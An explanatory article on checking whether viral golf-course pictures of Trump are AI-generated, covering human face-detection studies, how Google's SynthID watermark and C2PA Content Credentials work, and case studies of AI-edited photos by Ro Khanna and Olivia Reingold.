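People can do worse than chance because some AI faces look more real than real ones. Biometric Update's *Study finds people believe AI-generated faces are real, especially white ones* describes an experiment in which 124 participants judged 66 per cent of AI-generated white faces to be human, but only 51 per cent of the real faces. The people who made the most mistakes were also the most confident. University of Florida's *Deepfake faces appear “hyperreal.” These brain scans may explain why* (2026) reports that a new study found the same bias, which was stronger in older adults.

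The effect seems to depend on the photos researchers use for comparison. In two studies with 68 and 101 participants, described in *Hyperrealism in AI face detection is context-dependent*, Gauthier used faces from OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o and poor-quality webcam photos of real people. She concluded that the usual explanation, that generators draw unusually typical white faces, is insufficient. Her material is closer than most to the golf-course pictures, which also came from OpenAI's tools and circulated partly as poor copies.

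A natural talent for recognizing faces helps only a little in spotting AI-generated ones. In a study covered by PsyPost's *Why most people fail to spot AI-generated faces*, super-recognizers, who are exceptionally good at remembering and matching faces, scored 57 per cent on AI faces, about 7 per cent better than other motivated participants. Combining the answers of small groups improved the result further.

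### Whether training helps

Teaching people to look for glitches such as a sixth finger or odd earrings has had limited success. In *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces* (2026), Dawel, George and colleagues instead taught 45 people to pay attention to six general qualities of a face. AI faces tend to be more symmetrical, well-proportioned and attractive than real ones, and less distinctive, memorable and expressive.

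Scientific American's *How to spot an AI-generated face, according to science* explains that image generators learn patterns that millions of faces have in common and build each new face partly from them, so the result tends towards the average.

All 45 participants improved on faces they hadn't seen in training, and their mean accuracy nearly doubled. Accuracy can't exceed 100 per cent, so they must have started at about half right or less, which makes the gain less impressive than it sounds because guessing would have done roughly as well. Still, the best of them were nearly perfect by the end. A second group, which trained online, also improved.

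This probably wouldn't help with the golf-course pictures. Australian National University's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* (2026) reports that the researchers used faces from StyleGAN, an older family of generators, and don't yet know whether the training works on faces from other generators. StyleGAN faces are typically large portraits of people who don't exist, whereas the woman on the golf course is one figure in a wider scene and is pixelated in some copies. A symmetrical, attractive face is also hardly suspicious in itself.

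### How far the errors have gone

The best current generators usually draw hands with five fingers and spell large lettering correctly. Their remaining mistakes tend to be in small lettering, background faces and hands that touch something. The evidence is mostly individual cases, because no 2026 measurement of how often generators still get hands or lettering wrong had been found by 5 December.

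Flawed pictures still circulate. Besides the picture from May, Trump himself posted one in August that shows him standing between the Second World War generals George Patton and Douglas MacArthur. Payne (2026), in *Trump DID Post AI-Generated Image Of Himself With Patton, MacArthur*, found an OpenAI watermark and visual inconsistencies in it. All three men also wore historically inaccurate uniforms. A better generator could draw every button perfectly and still get the uniform wrong, so it is worth checking whether details are factually accurate as well as whether they are well drawn. For a picture set on a golf course, that might mean comparing the trees, the buildings and the shape of the bunkers with photos of the real club in West Palm Beach.

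Full Fact's *A fact checker's guide to spotting if something is AI* recommends checking for too many or too few fingers, arms, ears, toes and teeth. Ears are among the best features for telling two women apart, but they are hard to rely on in this case because a strange ear may be an error made by the image generator.

Individual cases also can't show how common errors are, because people notice the bad fakes. Someone who generates a picture with a mangled hand can quickly generate another and post only the one without the error.

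## Checking for an invisible watermark

As image generators improve, they make fewer mistakes with hands and lettering, so eventually a fake will contain none. A watermark doesn't depend on these mistakes, because a company adds it deliberately, whatever the picture's quality. Schenk and Novak found OpenAI's SynthID mark in all the golf-course pictures for which they published results.

The watermark check is the strongest technical evidence in the case. Its reliability depends on how often the detector reports a watermark in an unmarked picture, and on whether a watermark survives the cropping and compression that viral pictures go through. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind designed the system and gives test results for one version of it.

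### How SynthID marks a picture

SynthID has two main parts, both neural networks. The encoder takes a finished picture and returns a copy with slightly different pixel values. The decoder takes any picture and calculates a score, which should be high if the picture has been through the encoder and low if it hasn't. The decoder needs only the picture, so a fact-checker can use it without the original file or the prompt used to generate the image.

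Some other watermarks form while the generator is producing the picture. Gowal and colleagues chose to add theirs afterwards, so that one encoder could mark pictures from any generator, including future ones. This also made the system easier to offer to other companies. However, the mark always changes the finished picture a little. Adding it also takes extra time, which they tried to keep to a single-digit percentage of the generation time.

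The encoder fits the watermark's pattern to the content of the image, so a picture of a golfer and a picture of a cat get different patterns.

### What the two networks learn

Google trained the encoder and decoder together. In its simplest form, the problem they have to solve is:

$$\min_{f,g}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_X}\big[\,\ell(g(f(x)),+1)+\ell(g(x),-1)\,\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad d(x,f(x))\le\varepsilon$$

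Here $x$ is a picture, and $P_X$ is the range of pictures that Google wants to be able to mark. The encoder $f$ turns $x$ into a marked copy, $f(x)$. The decoder $g$ outputs $+1$ for "marked" or $-1$ for "not marked".

The symbol $\ell$ stands for a penalty, which is large when the decoder's answer differs from the correct one. The first penalty is for missing the mark in a marked picture, and the second is for reporting a mark in the unmarked version of the same picture. $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over all the pictures, and $\min$ means that the encoder and decoder are trained to make this average as small as possible. A decoder that always answered "marked" would avoid the first penalty but incur the second every time.

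The condition on the right keeps the mark invisible. The function $d$ measures how different the marked and unmarked copies look, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest difference allowed. Without this limit, the encoder could solve the problem by putting a visible "AI" label on the picture.

An encoder trained this way might produce a mark that disappears as soon as someone crops the picture. The next version of the problem therefore adds a random alteration, $\tau$, from a range of everyday changes, $P_T$:

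$$\min_{f,g}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_X,\ \tau\sim P_T}\big[\,\ell(g(\tau(f(x))),+1)+\ell(g(\tau(x)),-1)\,\big]$$

The limit on visible change still applies. The decoder now has to recognize the mark after someone has altered the picture, for example by tilting it slightly and saving it at lower quality. The unmarked pictures get the same alterations, so the decoder learns not to mistake traces of compression for a watermark.

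A larger $\varepsilon$ would make the mark tougher but easier to see. No formula for $d$ fully matches human eyesight, so Gowal and colleagues relied on people to judge whether the mark was invisible. During development, team members compared marked and unmarked copies side by side, zooming in, and tried to pick the marked one. The target was a success rate of 50 per cent, give or take 10, which is close to guessing.

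They also collected 10,000 ratings from other people for SynthID-O, the version they offer to partner companies. Half the ratings were of marked pictures and half of unmarked ones, and the raters looked for flaws without seeing the two copies together. SynthID-O added the fewest visible flaws of the eight watermarks compared. Zooming in on Trump's hat will therefore not reveal a watermark.

Invisible watermarks are harder to add to logos, sparse drawings and smooth colour gradients, which have little detail to hide a pattern in. A company can decide to leave nearly uniform images unmarked. A photo of people on a golf course shouldn't be difficult to mark, because the grass, trees and clothing provide enough detail.

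### What the hidden message is for

The mark can also contain a message, called the payload, which is a string of $C$ bits, each 0 or 1. The encoder then takes both the picture $x$ and the message $c$, and training penalizes the decoder for misreading bits. Longer messages are harder to hide and to recover, so designers must balance length against invisibility and toughness.

The payload lets several companies share one watermarking system. If each company puts its own message in the payload, a detector can find the mark and then read which company it came from. This is presumably how Google's website could identify OpenAI as the source of the marks in the Trump pictures. The paper appeared seven months before OpenAI adopted SynthID, so it doesn't cover what OpenAI puts in its payload or which version of the system it uses.

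In principle, a payload could also contain a number identifying the user, as in some research systems tested in simulations. OpenAI might be able to use such a number to trace the golf-course pictures to an account. OpenAI's announcement of SynthID doesn't mention anything like this, and the public result gives only the company's name.

Finding the mark is easier than reading the message it carries. In SynthID-O, that message is 136 bits long. After random alterations, the decoder read 99.59 per cent of the bits correctly, an average of about half a wrong bit per picture. After the harshest combinations of alterations, it read 89.46 per cent correctly, or about 14 wrong bits per picture. The test used no error correction, but a company could repeat information within the message so that a few wrong bits wouldn't matter.

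### Setting the threshold

Someone has to decide how high the decoder's score must be before the website reports a watermark. A higher threshold causes fewer false positives but more missed watermarks. Gowal and colleagues first choose an acceptable false positive rate, then find the threshold that produces this rate on pictures they know to be unmarked, and finally count how many marked pictures pass it.

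They are interested in false-positive rates far below 1 per cent. At the 0.1 per cent they used in their main test, the detector would wrongly flag about 1,000 of every million unmarked pictures.

A single threshold forces a yes or no even when the score is in between. The paper therefore describes a way to abstain, based on two sets of $n$ calibration pictures, one unmarked and one marked. The detector compares the new picture's score, $s(x)$, with the scores in both sets and calculates two p-values:

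$$p_0(x)=\frac{1+\text{number of unmarked pictures scoring at least } s(x)}{n+1}$$

$$p_1(x)=\frac{1+\text{number of marked pictures scoring at most } s(x)}{n+1}$$

A small $p_0$ means the score would be unusually high for an unmarked picture, and a small $p_1$ means it would be unusually low for a marked one.

Suppose each set has 999 pictures and the cut-off is 0.01. A new picture that scores higher than all the unmarked ones has a $p_0$ of 1/1,000. If its score is ordinary for a marked picture, $p_1$ might be about 0.5, and the detector can report a mark. For a tiny, blurry copy, perhaps 30 of the unmarked pictures score at least as high and 49 of the marked ones score no higher. Then $p_0$ is 0.031 and $p_1$ is 0.05. Both are above the cut-off, so the detector can't rule out either possibility and should abstain.

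If a company reports a mark only when $p_0$ is at or below a chosen level $\alpha$, it will flag at most a share $\alpha$ of unmarked pictures. This guarantee holds only if the new pictures resemble the calibration set. The set must also be large enough, because $p_0$ cannot be smaller than $1/(n+1)$. A company that wants a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent therefore needs at least 999 unmarked pictures.

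The calibration set can include cropped or compressed copies of the same picture, which makes it more like what people upload. Including these copies doubles the guaranteed limit to $2\alpha$, though Gowal and colleagues never saw the actual rate rise that far. Engineers can also update the set without retraining the networks, which is useful if people start uploading a new kind of picture.

### How well the mark survived testing

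To test SynthID-O, Gowal and colleagues watermarked 10,000 photos from ImageNet, a public collection for image recognition research. They then applied 30 kinds of alteration and counted how often the decoder still found the watermark. They ran the test once with the strength of each alteration chosen at random and once with the most severe setting. They set the detection threshold so that the false positive rate averaged 0.1 per cent across the most severe alterations.

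| Alteration | Marks found, random strength | Marks found, most severe |
|---|---:|---:|
| Colour | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| Noise | 99.98% | 99.96% |
| Overlays, such as text or logos | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| Image quality | 99.99% | 99.99% |
| Spatial changes, such as rotation | 99.98% | 99.97% |
| Combinations of alterations | 99.96% | 98.06% |
| All 30 kinds | 99.98% | 99.72% |

Combinations of edits are the most relevant to a viral picture, since one person may crop it, a platform may compress it and somebody else may add a caption. Even at the most severe setting, the decoder found about 98 per cent of the marks. The best competing system overall, Meta's Watermark Anything, found 56 per cent in that test, and some others found fewer than 10 per cent.

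These results make it plausible that a watermark could survive in the pixelated golf-course picture. But they come from the system's own developers, who also chose the alterations, and they don't measure the accuracy of the public website. Google may use a different threshold there, and OpenAI may use a different version of SynthID. The test also used only 512-by-512-pixel photos, while people upload pictures of many sizes and qualities.

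Besides the risk from everyday alterations, people can deliberately remove or forge watermarks. Gowal and colleagues acknowledge that perfect security is impossible.

### What Content Credentials record

OpenAI also attaches Content Credentials to its images. These are signed records that follow an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA. They are stored in the image file alongside the pixels, whereas SynthID is part of the pixels themselves.

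The record can give much more detail than a watermark. According to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), it can show where the content came from, how someone created or edited it, and who signed the information. Camera makers and news organizations use the same standard, so a record can help show that a photo is genuine as well as reveal that one is AI-generated. Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* compares the record to a digital passport. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in May that checking these records would show whether the origin "was AI or a camera" and whether anyone had used AI to edit the content, according to The National (2026).

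The signature protects the record from tampering. The software that creates the file calculates a short code, called a hash, from the image data, adds it to the record, and signs the record with a secret key. Anyone can use the matching public key to check who signed it. If somebody later changes the picture, its hash will no longer match the one in the record, and if they change the record, the signature check will fail. A valid signature shows who made the statements, but readers still have to decide whether to trust the signer.

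But the record is easy to lose. A screenshot copies the pixels into a new file without the signed data, and converting or resizing a picture can also remove the data. McKay (2026), in *Google Opens the Gates of AI Slop Hell*, points out that most social media services strip some or all of it from uploads, so a person spreading a fake may not have to remove it themselves.

Neither Schenk nor Novak reported finding Content Credentials in the Trump pictures. For copies from X, Threads or Instagram, this is almost no evidence either way, because a genuine photo downloaded from the same places would probably have none either. The files on the USAtoss website are more likely to have them, since a small site might publish a picture exactly as it received it. If one of those files still has OpenAI's signed record, that record could show how the picture was made in more detail than the watermark does.

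### OpenAI's verification page

OpenAI has added Content Credentials to its images since 2024. On 19 May 2026, it announced it would also add the SynthID watermark to images from ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex, and the service developers use to build on its models. It extended the watermark to audio in July. In October, it expanded the work to text in the EU to comply with the EU AI Act.

OpenAI said the two methods compensate for each other's weaknesses. Content Credentials give more information than a watermark but often disappear, while a watermark can survive a screenshot.

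The Trump pictures went through one of OpenAI's tools no earlier than May, unless the company began marking images before its announcement that month, or the marks are false positives or forgeries. The scene they show could be older, because people can edit old photos.

OpenAI launched a public verification page at the same time. The page checks uploaded files for both SynthID and Content Credentials from OpenAI, and it now accepts images, audio and PDFs. A picture from another company's generator should get no match, because the page is not a general test for AI.

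An OpenAI help page states that an image with either signal "was generated by OpenAI tools", but the company's verification page describes the signals as evidence that its tools "processed" the file. "Processed" is more accurate, because the mark also appears on real photographs that people have edited with ChatGPT.

The help page calls errors "rare" but gives no figure. It also warns that a match doesn't confirm that the image is accurate or in its proper context. If someone generated a picture of a golf lesson as an obvious joke and someone else later published it as news, the verification page would give the same result both times.

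### SynthID.com

Google introduced SynthID in August 2023, but for a long time the public had no way to check for it. In May 2025, Google's *SynthID Detector* announced a website for early testers, with a waiting list for journalists and researchers. At the end of 2025, Google added a SynthID check to its chatbot, Gemini. The website, SynthID.com, opened to everyone in October 2026.

Google's AI detection website appears to have opened on 7 October. Google's announcement, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (Kohli, 2026), has that date, and Gizmodo's *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes* (Novak, 2026) and *Google's AI detection website is now available* (Bell, 2026) both covered the launch that day. *Don’t Be Like Ro Khanna* (Novak, 2026), a Gizmodo article from 30 November about a genuine photo with the watermark, puts the launch in September, apparently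 by mistake.

The earlier fakes of Trump and Harp spread in mid-September, about three weeks before most people could use the site. By the time the Thanksgiving pictures appeared, anyone with a Google, Apple or ChatGPT account could log in and test them.

The site checks images, video and audio for marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, a South Korean internet company. At the launch, it was less clear whether the site covered Apple. Bell's article lists Apple among the companies whose content the site would flag, but Simons (2026), in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*, reported that support for Apple was still to come. A listed company may also mark only some of its tools' output. Nvidia's partnership, for example, began with videos from one model, Cosmos.

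A file can carry a SynthID mark if AI generated it or only edited it. Simons notes this, but earlier in the same article he wrote that the mark "almost guarantees" that AI generated the file, which is too strong.

According to Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, the site deletes an uploaded file after giving the result but keeps a "media signature" for 24 hours. It also prohibits bulk queries. Gowal and colleagues mention query limits as one way to protect a detector from attack.

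### What the Trump pictures showed

Schenk uploaded the three USAtoss pictures to SynthID.com one at a time and saved each result in the Wayback Machine. He also included screenshots in his article for Lead Stories.

The site reported that it had detected SynthID and that the media "was made or edited with OpenAI". It added that the media "may have been edited further since then".

In the second line of the result, "edited" covers real photographs that someone altered with OpenAI's tools, while in the caveat it refers to later changes, perhaps made in a program that adds no watermark. Someone could generate a picture of two golfers in ChatGPT, then paste in another face with ordinary software, and the watermark might well survive. So the result doesn't establish that OpenAI's tools produced everything in the picture. It also doesn't give a date or identify the user.

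Novak tested the social media versions for his 1 December article. He wrote that they "came back as fake" and that the watermark shows OpenAI's tools created the image. Both statements go beyond the detector's result. SynthID.com doesn't determine whether a picture is fake, and "made or edited" is broader than "created". Later in the article, Novak did warn that the watermark alone doesn't settle the matter.

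His most useful finding is that both the sharp and pixelated versions have the mark. If someone had used ChatGPT to sharpen a blurry but genuine photo, only the sharp copy would have it, so this simple explanation doesn't fit the copies he tested.

More complicated explanations are still possible. Someone may have put a real photo through an OpenAI tool before posting it anywhere, or made the pixelated copy from the sharpened one. An older copy without the mark would make such an explanation more plausible, but neither Schenk nor Novak reported finding one.

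Novak added that the watermark remains after people edit an image in conventional software such as Adobe Photoshop. The SynthID-O results support this for common edits, though no detector will find the watermark after every edit.

Anyone repeating the test should upload the largest available copy of each version, because different copies of the same picture can give different results. OpenAI's page is also worth trying, as it looks for Content Credentials too. Testers should record the exact wording of the result, since people easily turn "made or edited with OpenAI" into "confirmed fake" when they repeat it.

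### Why a missing mark proves little

Even if SynthID.com had found no watermark in the Trump pictures, they could have been entirely AI-generated. Novak demonstrated this problem on the day the site opened by uploading a picture he had generated with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI. The picture showed Trump on a golf course with Ken Paxton, the Texas attorney general, and Grimace, a purple McDonald's mascot.

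The site did not detect SynthID and reported that it was "unlikely" that one of Google's partners had made the picture with AI. It added that the image might have come from an organization outside the partnership, or from a partner that had not yet adopted SynthID. This was correct, because Grok's maker is not a partner. But a user who read only the first line could still have concluded that the picture of Trump and Grimace was a photograph.

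The word "unlikely" also leaves open the possibility that the check missed a watermark. OpenAI's help page lists this and three other reasons its check may find nothing: the Content Credentials are gone, the image came from an unsupported source, or it was made before OpenAI began using these signals. If the check finds neither a watermark nor Content Credentials, OpenAI draws no firm conclusion about whether its tools generated the image.

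A negative result can be confusing, as it was with the September pictures. Novak (2026), in *That Photo of Donald Trump Kissing Natalie Harp Has One Big Problem*, asked Gemini about one of them, and it reported no SynthID watermark. The same week, the BBC journalist Shayan Sardarizadeh tested the clear version with OpenAI's detector and got a match. Gemini's check was probably narrower. Google's help page describes it as a test for content from Google's own AI models, so an OpenAI picture could test negative and still have OpenAI's watermark.

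Sardarizadeh had more trouble with the blurry version. Nover and Waldvogel reported that neither company's detector flagged the first copy he checked, but he eventually found another copy that Google's did flag. If he had stopped after the first copy, he would have had a negative result for a picture he later concluded was fake.

A company's detector can also miss pictures from its own generator. Novak cites a Reuters investigation that found Meta's detection software sometimes failed to flag images from Meta's AI tools.

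Visible labels are even less reliable. In August, Google announced that it would let Gemini users turn off the visible watermark on their creations but would keep SynthID and the Content Credentials. A picture without a logo in the corner may therefore still have an invisible mark.

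## Telling an AI-edited photo from an invented scene

People can wrongly conclude that a photo is fake after a detector correctly finds an AI watermark in it. In November 2026, X users found AI watermarks in photos posted by a congressman and a journalist, and took the watermarks as signs of fakery. Both said they had used AI only to retouch real photographs. The congressman also published a copy without the watermark, which made his explanation much easier to believe.

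Someone could defend the golf-course pictures of Trump in the same way, by admitting that they used an AI tool but insisting that the kiss happened. A man who posted a similar picture in September said he had only sharpened it with ChatGPT.

### Why a small edit marks the whole picture

An ordinary photo editor blurs a face by changing only the pixels in the selected area. A chatbot's image generator usually makes a whole new picture, using the uploaded photo and the user's request, such as "blur the face on the left", as a guide. The watermark goes on last and covers the whole picture, including the parts that look unchanged.

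OpenAI hasn't published enough about its generator to show how closely it copies the areas a user wants to keep, and some editing tools paste those areas back from the original. The finished image gets the mark either way, so it would test positive whether the user asked to blur one face or invent two golfers. OpenAI warns on a help page that a signal alone doesn't show whether its tools generated or edited the content, or how much of it.

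Novak points out that people increasingly use chatbots for basic edits they could make with traditional tools. More real photographs will therefore have the mark, making it weaker evidence that a scene is invented.

Redrawing the picture can also change things the user never mentioned. These changes can make a real photo look fake, but they also give an investigator something to compare with the original.

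### Ro Khanna's football photo

On Saturday 28 November 2026, Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, posted a photo on X of himself watching the Michigan–Ohio State football game with his father, a Michigan fan. The post's ID number shows it was posted at 1:24 p.m. Eastern time. A caption in Novak's article about the case gives the date as 29 November, but the ID supports the date in the article's text.

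X users ran the photo through SynthID.com and OpenAI's verification page, and both found a watermark. A Community Note, a correction that X users write and rate, then appeared under the post: "This image is AI-generated, as confirmed by OpenAI's official verification tool."

The tool had not confirmed this, because OpenAI's products edit photos as well as generate them. The note's mistake was partly understandable, since OpenAI said when it announced the tool in May that it could help people answer the question "Was this generated with AI?"

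Khanna first replied at 7:57 the next morning, saying that AI had blurred "one of the family pictures" for privacy, according to Marsden's *Ro Khanna Admits Using AI on Football Photo After Community Note*. About an hour and a half later, he posted that he had blurred "some family photos" and attached a second copy of the picture, with plain white boxes over the framed photos in the room. He added that a vent in the picture really did look like that, presumably because people had taken it for an AI mistake.

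Novak reports that the detectors don't flag this second copy. He noticed that in the first copy, the AI had distorted two of the framed photos beyond recognition and removed a third. It isn't clear whether Khanna asked the tool to remove the third photo or the generator dropped it while redrawing the wall.

The second copy is good evidence because adding the watermark is much easier than removing it. Anyone can add it by asking ChatGPT to make a small change to a photo. To remove it, Khanna would have had to defeat a watermark designed to survive cropping and compression, then restore any detail he had damaged. That is possible, but it would take a lot of effort for an ordinary photo of two men watching football.

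The copy is convincing because it shows the same scene without the watermark and without the distortions in the picture frames. A missing watermark alone would prove little. The copy is incomplete, because the white boxes hide part of the room. Khanna could have made his case stronger by showing the camera file to a reporter, who could have checked the areas under the boxes without publishing them.

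Khanna produced the second copy about 20 hours after the first. By then, the Community Note already labelled the picture AI-generated. The note was still there when Novak wrote about the case on 30 November, and Novak reported the next day that many people remained unconvinced.

### Olivia Reingold's election-night photo

Olivia Reingold, a reporter for The Free Press, had a similar problem earlier that month. She posted a photo from an election-night party for Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic candidate in Michigan, and listed the designer goods she spotted there, including Valentino heels and a Chanel bag.

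Novak dates her post 3 October in his text and 3 November in a caption. The caption is right, because the post's ID number corresponds to 01:58 UTC on 4 November, which was 8:58 p.m. in Michigan on 3 November, election night.

Julia Black, a reporter at Vanity Fair, thought something was wrong with the photo. A colleague noticed that the bag didn't match the styles Chanel has sold and the shoes were oddly proportioned, with several holes in the straps that real Valentino shoes don't have. Black ran the photo through a detector, which identified it as AI-made, and Novak found the SynthID watermark in his own test.

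Reingold replied on 5 November that she had used ChatGPT only "to brighten and sharpen" a picture of a real woman. She wrote that the processed picture still showed a woman with Valentino shoes and a Chanel bag.

Novak calls the two cases very similar, and the watermark did get into both photos in a similar way. But Khanna's edit affected some picture frames in the background, while Reingold's affected the details she was writing about. Software that sharpens a blurry shoe has to estimate where the holes and buckles go. The woman may well have worn exactly those shoes to the party, but the processed photo is poor evidence of their brand.

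The evidence for Reingold's explanation is also weaker. Novak doesn't describe any test of an unprocessed copy, so the only support he gives is her word and the fact that sharpening would explain the odd shoes, though an invented picture could have the same faults. The simplest way to settle the question would be to compare the strap in the file from her camera with the strap in the version she posted.

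### Edits that change what happened

A photo can come from a real event and still be false in an important way. For example, Trump posted an altered picture of himself with Xi Jinping on 24 September 2026. The two men had met at Joint Base Andrews in Maryland the day before, and photographers recorded the meeting.

Madsen (2026), in *Trump delte manipuleret billede*, compared the version Trump shared with an AFP photograph. Trump grimaces in the original pictures as a bomber flies over, but in his version he stands up straight and salutes. One of the gloves he wore at the ceremony also seems to be missing. The plane, Xi's appearance and parts of the background differ, as do the face and clothes of the woman behind Trump, the official whom two outlets took for Harp. Artuch (2026), in *Trump vuelve a publicar una imagen falsa editada con IA*, a fact-check for the Spanish broadcaster RTVE, also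 concluded that someone had edited the picture with AI.

In January the White House's X account posted an altered photo of Nekima Levy Armstrong, who had been arrested over a protest at a church in Minnesota. Khaleej Times' *White House X account alters protester photo to add tears* (2026) reports that the alteration falsely showed her crying and that the account didn't disclose it.

People therefore need to know whether a camera recorded the part of the picture they are arguing about, not just whether the picture began as a photograph. In Khanna's photo, that part is the two men in front of the football game. In the golf-course pictures, it is the embrace. If someone added a woman to a genuine photo of Trump playing golf, the embrace would be as fictional as if AI had generated the whole picture.

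### The September photo of Trump and Harp

The best-documented dispute over a retouched picture in this story is about the one that went viral in September. It shows Trump and a blonde woman, both dressed in white, kissing on a golf course. People shared a sharp copy, in which the woman's right hand has six fingers, and a blurred one, in which fine details are hard to see. Little of her face is visible, so comparing her with Harp is less useful than it was for the November pictures.

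Nover and Waldvogel traced both copies to Monday 14 September. An X user identified as Mykhailo Rohoza shared the sharp copy in one of the first popular posts. The post's ID number shows that it was published at 6:54 p.m. Eastern. He later said he had meant it as a joke and that it had received more than 10 million views.

The same day, Keith Edwards, a left-wing YouTube commentator, used the sharp copy as a video thumbnail with "WTF" across it, but he didn't show or discuss it in the video. Edwards told Nover and Waldvogel that his team had found the picture online, hadn't altered it, and hadn't checked its source or whether the woman was Harp. He didn't answer when they asked where the team had found it.

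Novak linked to a blurred copy that an X user posted at 8:45 that evening. The user asked whether it showed Trump and Harp at his golf course in Ireland over the weekend, which gave fact-checkers a place and an approximate date to check.

Novak published his article the next day. Several chatbots had been inclined to accept the picture as real, but he and some X users noticed the extra finger. He didn't call the picture definitely fake, because sharpening a real but blurry photo might have added the finger. He thought it more likely that someone had blurred a clear fake to hide its mistakes.

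By Wednesday, Snopes had checked both copies. It found an OpenAI watermark in the sharp one but not in the blurred one, which was also too coarse to show the usual AI mistakes. Snopes wrote that the watermark confirmed the picture "was created or edited using OpenAI's generative AI tools", as quoted in Austin (2026), *Desperate Dem Fake AI Hoax of Trump Kissing Young Woman Goes Viral*. Raw Story, relying on a Daily Beast report, wrote in *Trump White House scrambles after ‘kissing’ photo with devoted aide goes viral* (2026) that the watermark indicated OpenAI's tools had "generated" the picture. This left out the possibility that the tools had edited an existing picture, which Rohoza would raise two days later.

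The Daily Beast also searched the major news agencies and found no authentic photo of Trump and Harp together, dressed in white on a golf course. The search was useful because photographers follow the president closely and the clothes are easy to recognize, but it couldn't rule out a private snapshot.

Along with its denial, the White House told Nover and Waldvogel that the picture came from Democrats with "nothing of substance" to offer. The denial is weak evidence, since a White House would probably also deny a real picture of this kind. There is even less evidence for the accusation against Democrats. Edwards's politics are well known, but the picture he used was apparently already online, and nobody has established who made it.

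On Thursday the BBC journalist Shayan Sardarizadeh described his checks in a nine-part thread on X. In the last of these checks, he found an OpenAI match for the sharp version, and Google's detector flagged one blurred copy. He concluded that both versions were fake but couldn't determine who had posted the picture first or which version was older.

### Which copy came first

On Friday 18 September Rohoza told Nover and Waldvogel that he had only sharpened a blurry copy with ChatGPT. If that is true, the OpenAI mark on the sharp copy came from his sharpening and doesn't show where the blurry picture came from. Hany Farid of Dartmouth College thought it more likely that the sharp copy came first and someone had blurred it.

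Both accounts fit most of the published evidence, though not equally well.

| Observation | If the blurred copy came first | If the sharp copy came first |
|---|---|---|
| The sharp copy has OpenAI's mark | Expected, because ChatGPT sharpened it | Expected, because OpenAI's tools made it |
| Some blurred copies show no mark | Expected, if no tool that adds a mark had handled them | Possible, if blurring or repeated copying destroyed the mark |
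| The sharp copy shows six fingers | Possible, if the blurred copy had them or ChatGPT added one | Possible, as a generator's mistake |
| The earliest copies with known dates are sharp | Possible, if earlier blurred posts went unnoticed or disappeared | Expected |

The sharp copy would carry the mark under either account, so its mark doesn't help us choose between them. The missing mark on the blurred copies slightly favours Rohoza's account, because SynthID usually survives a loss of quality, as it did in the pixelated November picture. Someone could still have made the September blur from a marked picture, but only by degrading it so badly that the detector missed the mark.

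The dates suggest the opposite, because Rohoza posted the sharp copy almost two hours before the blurred post that Novak linked to. The timing alone is weak evidence, since the blurred post may have repeated an older one, and Rohoza couldn't remember who had posted the copy he found.

Edwards's thumbnail could be more informative. Raw Story says the picture "was first traced" to it, which suggests that the thumbnail appeared before Rohoza's post. If so, Rohoza's use of ChatGPT can't easily explain this earlier sharp copy. The video's publication time wouldn't settle the order by itself, since YouTube lets people replace a thumbnail later.

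Comparing the thumbnail with Rohoza's copy in detail would help. If he sharpened a blurry picture himself, the generator would have made up the small details, such as the folds in the clothes and individual blades of grass. Another person sharpening the same blurry picture would almost certainly get different details. If the two sharp copies match that closely, one came from the other or both came from the same earlier sharp picture. Rohoza could also support his account with his ChatGPT history, if he still has it, because it should contain both the blurry picture he uploaded and the result.

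The sixth finger is hard to reconcile with Rohoza's account. He told Nover and Waldvogel that all six fingers were "already present in the image I found", but Snopes found the blurred version too coarse to show this kind of mistake. Rohoza may have found a better copy than the one Snopes examined, or he may have looked back at the sharp version and assumed that the blurry one was the same. He denies making the picture, and there is no evidence that he did.

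His statement, if true, also weakens the case for a real kiss, because it rules out the explanation that ChatGPT added both the watermark and the finger to a real photo. If the finger was already there, an earlier program must have either generated the scene or redrawn the hand.

Another of Novak's reasons for thinking the sharp copy came first was that digital cameras don't need to produce blurry, pixelated pictures. This argument is fairly weak, because a phone at maximum zoom can take a very poor picture of people across a golf course, and a few rounds of screenshots will make a good photo look bad.

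### What the Google mark adds

Neither account explains why Google's detector flagged one of the blurred copies. Ordinary blurring wouldn't add a Google watermark, and neither would sharpening in ChatGPT. Farid said that detectors from two companies had flagged the blurred picture, and he took this as a sign that someone may have tried to enhance it again. On that reading, someone put a blurred copy through a Google tool such as Gemini and posted the result, which other people then copied. The watermark would then date from late in the picture's history and wouldn't show which copy came first.

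Someone could also have used Google's tool at the beginning to generate a soft, low-quality picture, which Rohoza then sharpened with ChatGPT. This would fit his account, but the scene would still be invented. If so, the oldest blurred copies should have Google's mark, or have had it before people degraded them. The first step would be to sort the blurred copies by date and test each one.

OpenAI also uses SynthID, so a flag from Google's detector doesn't necessarily mean the mark was Google's. Nover and Waldvogel don't say which of Google's checks Sardarizadeh used or quote the result. Finding OpenAI's mark on the blurred copy would favour Farid's view, because that copy could have inherited the mark from the sharp one.

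The sharp copy probably came first, mainly because sharp copies were circulating early and the sixth finger is hard to reconcile with Rohoza's account. The evidence only slightly favors this order, and an earlier blurred post could easily overturn it. The evidence that the kiss is fake is stronger and doesn't depend on the order, because a fake could have started out sharp or blurred.

### How to separate an edit from an invention

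The most useful thing to ask for is the original file from the person who took the photo. According to Google, an original can contain the camera model, the date and the camera settings. People can forge this data, so it also helps to ask for the frames taken just before and after. Most phones store photos in order, and a consistent series of a moving scene is much harder to fake than a single picture. The person's response can also be informative, though they may refuse only because the photo shows a child or the inside of a home.

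If the photographer is unknown, the next best evidence is a copy without the watermark. A camera photo edited with AI must have existed without the watermark before the edit, although that version may never have left the owner's phone. If the scene was invented by a tool that always adds a watermark, an unmarked copy could exist only if the watermark was lost later.

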